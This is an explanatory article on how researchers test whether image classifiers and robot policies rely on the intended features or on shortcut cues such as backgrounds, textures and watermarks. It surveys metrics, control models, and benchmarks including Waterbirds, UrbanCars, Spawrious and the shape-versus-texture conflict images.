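# Testing Whether Vision Models Rely on Task-Relevant Features

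## What it means for a vision model to rely on a feature

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer, such as the name of a bird or the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of images on which its answer matches the label people gave. Accuracy doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer. The model may use a *task-relevant feature*, a property of the image that the label is about, such as the shape of the bird. It may also use a *shortcut cue*, such as the water behind the bird, which predicts the label in the training images but isn't what the task is about. Shortcut cues are a practical concern because they may stop predicting the label in images from other sources.

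In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of the problem. They trained two networks to tell stars from moons, with one shape in each 200 by 200 pixel image. In the 4,000 training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. In the 2,000 test images, either shape could appear anywhere. The first network was fully connected, meaning that each pixel has its own weights, so the same white dot can affect the output differently in different corners. It classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 51.0% of the test images. A rule based on location alone would give about the same scores, since a randomly placed shape lands in one of its usual quarters half the time. The second network was convolutional. It slides the same small filters over the whole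 image and then, in this design, averages their responses, which discards most information about location. It scored 100% on both sets.

At least three rules solve the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on new images with the same pattern, so only images that break the pattern can separate them. The test images broke the link between shape and location but kept the stars bigger than the moons. The convolutional network's perfect score therefore rules out the location rule but not pixel counting, which would have to be tested with shapes of random size.

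People in the field often compare a vision model that relies on the wrong feature to Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s for appearing to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, who tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Harder sums would never have exposed this, because the questioner would have known those answers too. Critics have pointed out that Pfungst never managed the complementary test of deliberately giving Hans false body language and getting predictably wrong answers.

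Nothing in ordinary training steers a network away from such cues. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them to reduce a single number, which measures the mismatch between the network's answers and the labels. For the stars and moons, using location reduces that number just as well as using shape. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. According to research reviewed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), networks also rely on simple cues even when a more informative feature is available, if that feature is harder to learn.

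### Reliance as a change in the output

To say that a model relies on a cue is to say what would happen if the cue were different. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of models that turn images and an instruction into actions, has a convenient notation. It divides an image into U, the visual information the task needs, and Z, a cue the task does not need. If f(U, Z) is the model's output, then reliance on the cue is the expected size of the change in that output when the cue changes from Z to Z′ and U stays as it was:

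R = E |f(U, Z′) − f(U, Z)|

The E stands for an average over images, and the vertical bars keep rises and falls from cancelling out.

An invented example shows how measuring reliance differs from counting errors. A model gives three photographs of cows on grass a probability of "cow" of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.94. An editor moves the same cows to a beach, and the probabilities fall to 0.46, 0.70 and 0.86. The drops are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.08, so reliance on the background averages 0.26. If anything above 0.5 counts as "cow", the model has made one mistake, and accuracy reflects the background's effect on the first photograph but not on the other two. When the editor instead keeps the grass and replaces each cow with a horse, the probability of "cow" falls by 0.8 on average. The model therefore relies on both the animal and the background, but more on the animal.

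*RoentMod*, a study built around a tool for editing chest X-rays, measures something close to this. It added the signs of one disease to X-rays without any findings and recorded how far the model's predictions for other diseases moved. The size of that change is specific to the edit and the set of images. A beach background may move the output more than a snowy one, and an edit that also alters the cow's outline changes U as well as Z.

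A drop in accuracy is an even cruder measure, because a model can fail without following the cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* avoids this problem by measuring a shortcut rate. Its test cases swap the usual pairings, so that the instruction calls for one action and the visual cue suggests another. The shortcut rate is the percentage of all these cases in which the model attempts the action the cue suggests, so other kinds of failure do not raise it.

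High reliance on a feature is not always a fault. In a medical image, for instance, the patient's age can be partly legitimate evidence. A good model must also sometimes use a feature that carries no information about the label by itself.

### Present, decodable, used, sufficient

Discussions of shortcuts often run together four claims that need different evidence. Take a hospital's watermark in the corner of an X-ray.

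The weakest claim is that the watermark appears in the images and correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Anyone can check this without a model by counting how often the two occur together.

A network processes an image in successive steps called layers, and the numbers a layer computes are the network's *representation* of the image at that layer. A property, such as the presence of the watermark, is *decodable* if a separately trained predictor can recover it from those numbers. The usual predictor is a *linear probe*. Researchers freeze the network, take the representation h, and fit weights W and an offset b so that ŷ = g(Wh + b) predicts the property, where g turns the weighted sums into an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting networks, notes that a representation can hold information that no later step uses, such as leftovers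 from earlier processing, so a successful probe does not show that the network relies on the property. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A more flexible probe may learn the property for itself instead of revealing structure that was already there.

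A model relies on the watermark if it uses the watermark to produce its answer. Testing this takes an intervention, in which someone changes the watermark, or the part of the representation that carries it, and checks whether the answer changes. Decodability is a poor substitute for this test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in networks that count objects, some parts of the representation revealed the count without affecting the answer, while others affected the answer although probes recovered little from them.

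Last, the watermark is *sufficient* if the model gives the diagnosis from the watermark alone, with the lungs blanked out. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a lush hilly landscape with no animals in it as a "herd of grazing sheep". A feature can be sufficient without being heavily used, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives "cow" a probability of 0.80 for an empty meadow, 0.97 for a cow on grass and 0.95 for the same cow on a beach. Grass alone is enough to produce the answer, but when a cow is present, replacing the grass with a beach lowers the probability by only 0.02. Conversely, some cues shift every answer slightly but don't decide any of them.

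None of the four claims implies that the model ignores the task-relevant feature. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image models, used heat maps, which score each pixel for its importance to the output, to examine a model that detects enlarged hearts. The maps highlighted both pacemakers and the heart. These are only a few example maps, so they illustrate the possibility that a model relies on both features more than they measure it. The possibility is important because asking whether a model relies on the heart or the pacemaker can wrongly assume that it relies on only one.

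### What counts as a shortcut

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on images like the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. Other researchers call a feature a shortcut when its correlation with the label is not causal. A third group uses the term for a brittle feature, one that tiny deliberate changes to the pixels can disrupt.

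Whether a hospital watermark counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that learns to detect COVID-19 from the X-rays of four hospitals. Infection affects which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital determines the watermark, so the disease indirectly affects the watermark, just as it affects how cloudy the lungs look. The watermark is therefore not a shortcut if "shortcut" means a feature "not causally related to the label". It is also hardly brittle, because it is large and plain. But the model can't use it at a fifth hospital that has no watermark, so it is a shortcut if the term means a feature that stops working when the data distribution changes.

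Li and colleagues cite Bellamy and colleagues for the causal definition, but read it loosely. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a shortcut if at least one of the causal routes connecting it with the label exists in training but does not carry over to the place of use. The route may run from label to feature, from feature to label, or from a common cause to both. By this definition, the watermark is not a shortcut for a model used only in the four hospitals. The definition also means that researchers cannot identify shortcuts from training data alone; they need to know how the images were produced.

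Bell and Wang give a contrasting example, in which a feature is predictive without being a cause. The tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so a model could predict the tide fairly well from the light for as long as there is a moon, though neither causes the other. They also criticise defining shortcuts as correlations that fail when the data distribution changes. No rule survives every conceivable change, so every correlation counts as a shortcut unless researchers name the changes they care about. In the 287 papers they surveyed, the objections were to correlations that fail to generalise (44%), irrelevant ones (36%), harmful ones (28%) and ones a human would not use (18%), with some papers giving several reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. In practice, then, researchers mostly use "shortcut" to mean a mismatch between what a model does and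 what its developers wanted, so a test result means little until the developers have said what they wanted.

Li and colleagues propose a more exact measure, which compares two features using pairs of images in which they conflict. With the stars and moons, one kind of pair has the same shape on different diagonals of the canvas, and the other has different shapes on the same diagonal. A pair scores 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if it doesn't, and we then subtract 1 if the two labels agree. A model that follows location gives the two images in the first kind of pair different answers, although their labels agree, so it scores 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the two images in the second kind the same answer, although their labels differ, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1. The *shortcut bias* is half the gap between the average scores for the two kinds of pair, in this case (1 − (−1))/2 =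 1, the largest possible value. A model that goes by shape scores 0 on both kinds and has a bias of 0.

This definition is appealing because one can compute it, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that, as long as some feature matches the labels exactly, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut in their sense. Having such a shortcut therefore doesn't distinguish a model that follows watermarks from one that is just mediocre.

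### Checking the test itself

A test for shortcuts can give misleading results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that heat maps, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a similar failure in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used the standard analysis of the time to find brain regions that predicted social emotions.

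Experimenters can check a test by running it on models for which the answer is already known. A *positive control* is a model known to rely on the cue, and a *negative control* is a model known not to. For location, a sound test should flag the fully connected star-and-moon network but not the convolutional one. With many such models, experimenters can count the test's errors. If it flags 18 of 20 positive controls and 5 of 20 negative controls, it misses 10% of the positive controls and raises false alarms on 25% of the negative ones. Both rates matter, because a test that flags every model misses no positive controls but raises a false alarm on every negative one. Experimenters can also insert a *planted cue*, make it stronger in steps, and check that the test's score rises with it.

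However, a model may not learn to rely on a cue planted in its training images. Both star-and-moon networks were trained on the same kind of images with the same cue, and one ignored it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of whether a control model relies on the cue. Sometimes the model's design provides that evidence, as when a network averages over location and so cannot use location as a cue. Otherwise, it has to come from the model's behaviour on *conflict images*, in which the cue indicates one class and the task-relevant feature indicates another.

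Plausible detectors can do badly in such trials. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial representations in which a few of the numbers differed between two groups of people by a set amount, from zero to two standard deviations. Three detectors flagged a difference every time, even when there was none. Four never flagged one at any strength, though this was not an entirely fair test, since they need a training history or predictions that the artificial data lacked. At 0.2 standard deviations, five detectors flagged the difference, including the three that always did, but a linear probe missed it. From 0.8 upward, eight did. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms but missed the weakest signal.

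Those trials test whether information can be detected in a representation, which is the claim of decodability. No model was giving answers, so the trials cannot show whether a detector can detect reliance. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as a sign of possible risk that needs further investigation.

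## Training models on images with a planted cue

Researchers can study reliance in a model that gives real answers, and still know which shortcut was available to it, by creating the shortcut themselves. They plant a cue in the training images, control how often it agrees with the label, and then test the trained model on images where the cue and the label disagree.

### How the experiment works

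Suppose the task is to name a handwritten digit, and the planted cue is the texture that fills its strokes. The experimenters assign one texture to each of the ten digits, say stripes to 3 and dots to 7. When they prepare a training image of a 3, they fill it with stripes with probability p, and otherwise pick one of the nine other textures at random. This probability is the *cue precision*. At p = 1 the texture gives away every label, and at p = 0.1 it says nothing about the label. After training, they run the model on four kinds of test image:

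- Matched images keep the pairing from training, such as a striped 3.
- Conflict images break it, such as a dotted 3.
- Cue-suppressed images weaken or remove the texture and leave a plain 3.
- Object-suppressed images keep the stripes but make the digit very hard to recognise.

Conflict accuracy is the share of conflict images for which the model predicts the digit shown, and the cue-choice rate is the share for which it predicts the digit that belongs to the texture. The two needn't add up to 100%, because the model can also predict one of the other eight digits. Some cue choices are accidental. A model that gets 60% of conflict images right and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong digits will predict the texture's digit for about 4.4% of all conflict images, so only a rate well above that suggests it is relying on the texture.

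Low conflict accuracy could mean that the model never learned the digits, or that it learned them but the texture overrides them. Accuracy on the plain digits helps to tell these explanations apart.

Cue precision is easy to misread, since 0.75 looks like three quarters of a perfect cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, also express it as mutual information, the number of bits that the texture T reveals about the label Y. With K equally common classes, this is:

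I(Y; T) = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the texture, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For ten classes, the first term is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. At p = 0.75, the second term is 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 = −0.31 and the third is 0.25 × log₂ (0.25/9) = −1.29, which leaves 1.72 bits. A texture that matches the label three times out of four therefore carries about half the information of one that always matches. At p = 0.5, it carries 0.74 bits, less than a quarter.

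### What happens as the cue becomes more reliable

Park and colleagues began with four drawn shapes and four textures, with the shape as the label. They trained a small convolutional network and a small transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them. When the texture was highly predictive of the label, the convolutional network got 89.4% of matched images right but only 5.6% of conflict images, and it chose the texture's class in 87.9% of the conflict images. The transformer got 100% of matched images and 3.8% of conflict images right, so the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks.

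Training order made a large difference. When the convolutional network trained on random textures first, its conflict accuracy rose to 81.2%, while its accuracy on matched images hardly changed (87.7%). Degrading the early images while keeping the link between texture and label helped less.

In a second experiment, with textured digits, two small networks first trained at various cue precisions, then for one more epoch (one pass through the training set) on images that favoured the shortcut. The convolutional network's conflict accuracy was 63.3% after early training at p = 0.25, 12.5% at p = 0.75 and 3.2% at p = 1. The network that used attention between patches scored 95.4% at p = 0.25 and 48.0% at p = 1. Both networks relied more on the cue when it had been more precise in early training, but to very different degrees.

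In the next experiment, Park and colleagues trained only the last step of the model, a linear probe that names the digit. They fitted a probe on each of ten fixed ways of turning an image into numbers: seven trained networks, two networks with random weights, and the raw pixels. They varied the cue precision only in the images used to fit the probe. They repeated this with seven representations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, after laying a semi-transparent texture over each photograph. The table shows the averages, with the information in bits calculated from the formula.

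| Cue precision | Information (bits) | Digits: matched accuracy | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: texture choice | Photographs: conflict accuracy | Photographs: texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
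| 1.00 | 3.32 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Matched accuracy rises all the way down the table while conflict accuracy falls, so anyone who looked only at matched images would pick the probe that does worst on conflict images. Most of the drop in conflict accuracy comes between 0.75 and 1. A likely reason is that at 0.75 a quarter of the training images still contradict the texture, so a probe that follows the texture is penalized for getting those images wrong, while at 1 there are no such images to penalize it.

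With the texture removed, the probes fitted at p = 1 named the object in 35.6% of photographs, about three times their conflict accuracy, so they had kept some information about the objects that the texture was overriding. Probes fitted at p = 0.75 were nearly as accurate on texture-free photographs as those fitted at p = 0.10 (62.7% against 65.9%), but their conflict accuracy was 12 points lower. A model can learn the task-relevant features almost as well as it would have without the cue and still misclassify images because of the cue. The object-suppressed photographs are a rougher test. CIFAR-10 doesn't include object outlines, so Park and colleagues blurred each photograph and mixed it at 10% with 90% texture.

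Park and colleagues tested whether the low-precision probes looked better on conflict images only because they had fitted their training data less closely. They compared two probes on the same transformer with nearly equal matched accuracy, 89.4% and 89.1%. The first, trained at p = 0.5, got 72.5% of conflict images right. The second, trained on degraded images whose texture still predicted every label, got 3.7%. The general pattern also held for fainter and stronger overlays, and a smaller test with grey textures ruled out colour as the whole explanation.

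The encoders, the networks that produced the representations, stayed fixed throughout, and two of them had random weights. The experiment therefore shows how easily a shortcut classifier can be fitted to a representation when the cue predicts the label. It doesn't show how the encoder was formed or whether it relied on texture in its original training, a reservation Park and colleagues also make. The representations differed most in how well a linear probe could recover the digit's shape. Texture was easy to recover from all of them. Where shape was also easy to recover, probes fitted at low cue precision did better on conflict images.

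To study the effect of training history, Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the overlaid photographs. Networks first trained at p = 0.10 reached 30.5% conflict accuracy and predicted the texture's class 6.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% and 74.7% for those first trained at p = 0.75. They then fine-tuned the networks on shortcut-rich images. After one epoch, the p = 0.10 networks had fallen to 4.7% conflict accuracy and predicted the texture's class 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, every network predicted the texture's class every time. The early advantage was modest, since guessing would score 10%, and most of it disappeared in a single epoch. A conflict test run before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

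### Are planted cues too simple?

A texture laid over a photograph is an obvious cue, and the cues that models learn in practice may be subtler. If so, these experiments could overstate how readily models rely on shortcuts, or how well a test detects them.

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to vary the cue. It compared a local cue with a diffuse one in all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The local cue was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The diffuse cue was a pattern of random noise over the whole image, barely visible to people and different for each class. Only 30% of the training images contained a cue, but the cue always matched the label. Ordinary networks learned to rely on both kinds of cue. They did very well on test images with the usual cue and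 badly on images with the other class's cue.

Dagaev and colleagues also proposed a way to detect such cues. They reasoned that a very small network can learn little except shortcuts, so a dataset may contain a shortcut if a very small network scores nearly as well as a large one. On ordinary handwritten digits, the simplest kind of classifier scored 90.8% and a large network 99.6%. When colour identified the digit, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 97.0% and 99.9%. The large network trained on these coloured digits scored only 38.4% on uncoloured ones.

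A small network's confidence also predicted whether an individual image contained a cue, with 91.5% accuracy for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise. The large network's confidence gave about 70% accuracy for both, which is no better than always guessing "no cue", since 70% of the images had none.

Spreading a cue over the whole image therefore made it barely harder to find. But the method only works on cues simple enough for a tiny network to learn, as both of these were. It would miss a natural shortcut that takes a large network to learn, and it could wrongly report a shortcut in a task that is just easy.

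More recent work shows that the kind of cue affects how strongly a model relies on it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the type of clothing with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Another set with no such cue served as a negative control.

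They then split each test image in two. A foreground-only image shows the garment on a plain background of average colour, and a shortcut-only image shows just the cue, for instance the coloured square on the same plain background. If A_FG and A_SC are the model's accuracies on the two kinds of image, the *foreground preference* is:

Φ = A_FG − A_SC

A model that names 40% of the garments from the foreground alone and 90% from the cue alone has Φ = −50 percentage points. When the cue was a coloured square, a convolutional network with ordinary training relied more on the cue than on the garment at every precision, even 0.5. When the cue was a background or a tint, the network usually relied more on the garment at low precision and shifted to the cue only as the precision rose. On the control set, it clearly relied more on the garment.

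Shortcut-only images measure whether the cue is sufficient, but not how heavily the model relies on it. They are also hard to make cleanly, because cutting trousers out of a background leaves a hole in the shape of trousers. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained models on images without the garment, they covered it with a circle to hide its shape. In the shortcut-only test images with backgrounds, they filled the garment's area with the average colour, which could leave a recognisable silhouette if the fill followed the garment's edge.

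### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Several standard image sets use photographic backgrounds as the cue, which makes them more like naturally occurring shortcuts. The best known is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

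The two bird types and two backgrounds define four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is useful because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training images, so a model could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only 1.2 points. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

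That 60.0% depends on the training settings as well as the images, so a single Waterbirds score means little without those settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, the same network scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on its worst group. When training stopped after one epoch, it scored 93.8% and 6.7%. Neither network had fitted all the training images, and both fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

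Worst-group accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance, because a group may score low if its birds are hard to recognise on any background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group and found that worst-group accuracy fell notably for most training methods, in one case by about 34.7%. The score thus depends on the species in the group as well as on the background. The study also used a version of Waterbirds that corrects wrong labels in the original.

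One of the star-and-moon networks did not use its planted cue, and networks may also fail to use the background in Waterbirds. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Waterbirds to check whether their method could separate the bird from the background inside a representation. They fitted probes to the representations of three large pretrained networks (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), but dropped the test as noisy and uninformative because these models "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". They report this in an appendix, without figures or an explanation, so it is weak evidence about those networks in general.

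The remark is still plausible. Park and colleagues also fitted probes to DINOv2 and a ViT, and the average probe did follow the texture, but strongly only when the texture predicted every label. In 5% of the Waterbirds training images, the background doesn't match the bird, and a good pretrained network may make the bird so easy to recognise that a probe gains little from the background. Researchers can't treat a model trained on Waterbirds as a positive control until they have checked its answers on conflict images.

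### Two cues at once

Waterbirds has only one planted cue, while natural images usually contain several. To study several cues at once, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset, described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). Each image shows a car in the centre and another object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The planted cues are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other.

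Both cues therefore agree with the car in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of training images, exactly one disagrees in 9.5%, and both disagree in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 8,000 images, split evenly between the two types of car, so both cues disagree with the car in only about 20 images.

Worst-group accuracy tends to reflect only those rarest combinations, so Li, Evtimov and colleagues also report three gaps. These measure how far accuracy falls, compared with images distributed as in training, when the background disagrees with the car, when the object does, and when both do. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives figures for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The model's accuracy was 98.5% on the training mix, and fell by 8.3 points when only the background disagreed, by 10.1 when only the object did, and by 61.4 when both did. If the two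 effects added up, the last drop would be about 18 points. It seems that the car and one helpful cue are usually enough for the model to answer correctly. A test that changes one cue at a time can therefore make a model look much less reliant on cues than it is.

UrbanCars images are made of separate layers, so researchers can also replace one layer and leave the rest alone. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ only in the background, which comes close to the definition of reliance. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background changed the ResNet-50's answer for 22.9% of images, and swapping the object changed it for 18.0%.

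A benchmark with two cues can also show whether a training method that reduces reliance on one cue increases reliance on the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many methods did this, hence the "Whac-A-Mole" in their title. With a single cue, those methods would have appeared successful.

### Generated dogs and swapped backgrounds

By 2023, some researchers thought Waterbirds had become too easy. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, point out that one training method already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on it, and that balancing class sizes removes most of the difficulty. Their own dataset has 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, such as jungle, beach and snow. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used an image-captioning model to discard those with no visible dog. The filter seems to have worked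 well. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) later used an object-outlining tool to find the dogs, and the tool failed on fewer than 0.1% of the images.

In the one-to-one version of *Spawrious*, each breed has its own usual background in the training data. In the hardest setting, 97% of bulldog images in one part of the training data and 87% in another show a jungle, and the rest show a beach. At test time, every bulldog is on a mountain, the usual background for dachshunds in training, and every corgi is in the jungle. An ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, classified 65.7% of the test images correctly.

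The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In its hardest setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The background narrows four breeds to two, and the model has to use the dog itself to choose between them. The test images swap the background pairs, so a model that always used the background to rule out two breeds would get every image wrong. The ResNet-18 scored 47.0%, so it did not always follow the background, but it was far from ignoring it.

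Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by trying out combinations and seeing how badly an ordinary model did. They have no theory of why some combinations are harder than others. The low scores on the hard versions are therefore partly a result of this selection, and they don't indicate how often natural backgrounds mislead models.

ImageNet-9 comes closer to that question, because nobody planted the cue in its training images. *Noise or Signal* (2020) uses nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and edits only the test images. In Mixed-Same, each object appears on the background of another image from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class and so carries no information about the label. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain visible traces of cutting and pasting,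 which could lower accuracy by themselves, but comparing the two largely cancels this effect. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would be misleading, because the originals have no such traces.

The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five networks trained on only the nine classes. On one set of images that showed only backgrounds, the nine-class networks classified 41.5% to 45.7% correctly, while the others classified 11.9% to 20.7% correctly. Guessing would give about 11%. Natural backgrounds thus have a substantial effect on these models, but a much smaller one than a perfect planted cue had on the probes of Park and colleagues.

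### Crossing instructions and cues in robots

The same design works for robot policies, which are models that control a robot's actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, whose shortcut rate the previous section described, trained policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue. In one simulated setup, the camera viewed the scene from a different angle for each task. The test then paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint.

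When the viewpoints differed most, a policy called π0 succeeded in 70% of trials with the usual pairs of task and viewpoint and in none of the crossed trials. In 99% of the crossed trials, it attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. Another policy, SmolVLA, succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials but never attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. Success rates alone would not have shown that only π0 was following the cue. Both policies had trained on the same demonstrations, so reliance on a cue depends on the model as well as the data.

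The researchers repeated the test with a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green one always went right. SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of crossed trials and never followed the cup's colour. When the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, its success rate fell to 47.5% and its shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. The shortcut rate of a SmolVLA variant built on a different vision-language model rose from 17.5% to 100%. Each condition had only one trained model and 40 crossed trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise to 100% is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

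The study also tested a training method that discourages policies from using the image to identify the task. In the simulated viewpoint test, the method cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in crossed trials from 0% to 48%. Linear probes fitted after training could still predict the task from the policies' visual representations, even though π0 no longer followed the cue.

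## Changing or removing one cue in the test image

Most models in use learned from photographs whose cues nobody deliberately added or counted. Researchers can still test such a model by editing ordinary photographs, either to create conflict images or to suppress one feature. The long debate about whether networks recognise objects by texture or shape shows that these two methods can give opposite impressions of the same network.

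### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture, such as fur or skin, to recognise objects. Many researchers had assumed that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. This result alone did not show that they had been using texture, because networks often fail on any image that looks unlike their training images.

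Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer to make conflict images. A trained network processes a content photograph and a style photograph. Its activations at each position represent the content. Correlations between its filters, averaged over all positions, represent the style, because they record which small patterns occur together but not where. An algorithm then adjusts a new image until it matches the content of the first photograph and the style of the second. Combining a cat with a close-up of elephant skin gives a cat-shaped figure with wrinkled grey skin. ResNet-50 gave this image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

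The full test had 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. Four networks classified them, and so did ten people, who saw each image briefly and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

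To test whether the training data caused this preference, Geirhos and colleagues redrew ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, although it had never trained on them. They concluded that ordinary ImageNet training makes networks favour texture, and that learning shape instead makes them more robust.

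### Problems with the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of this experiment. One is that the texture images also contain shape and colour. Some of the "textures" for man-made objects were photographs of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a small bottle, but the test counts this as a texture decision.

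Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape cue is limited to the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, so the texture's class has an advantage it would not have in a photograph. The last criticism is that the human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

Another problem is that the shape bias score doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the images are hard to recognise at all. Even when convolutional networks could choose only among the test's own categories, they named the shape's class for about 20% of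 the images and the texture's class for about 30%. The score ignores the remaining images, for which they named neither class.

As a result, a network can seem to gain a preference for shape while it is getting worse at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues gradually degraded several ResNets by storing the numbers inside them with fewer and fewer bits. The shape bias measured by the conflict test grew, even though results on cleaner images showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture.

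Those cleaner images come from a replacement test that takes its shape and texture images from different classes. It uses ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, to test shape and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, to test texture. A model scores 1 if the correct class is its top prediction, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But isolated cues test whether a feature is sufficient, not how much the model relies on it. The result also depends on whether the chosen shape classes are as easy to recognise as the chosen texture classes.

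### Removing one feature at a time

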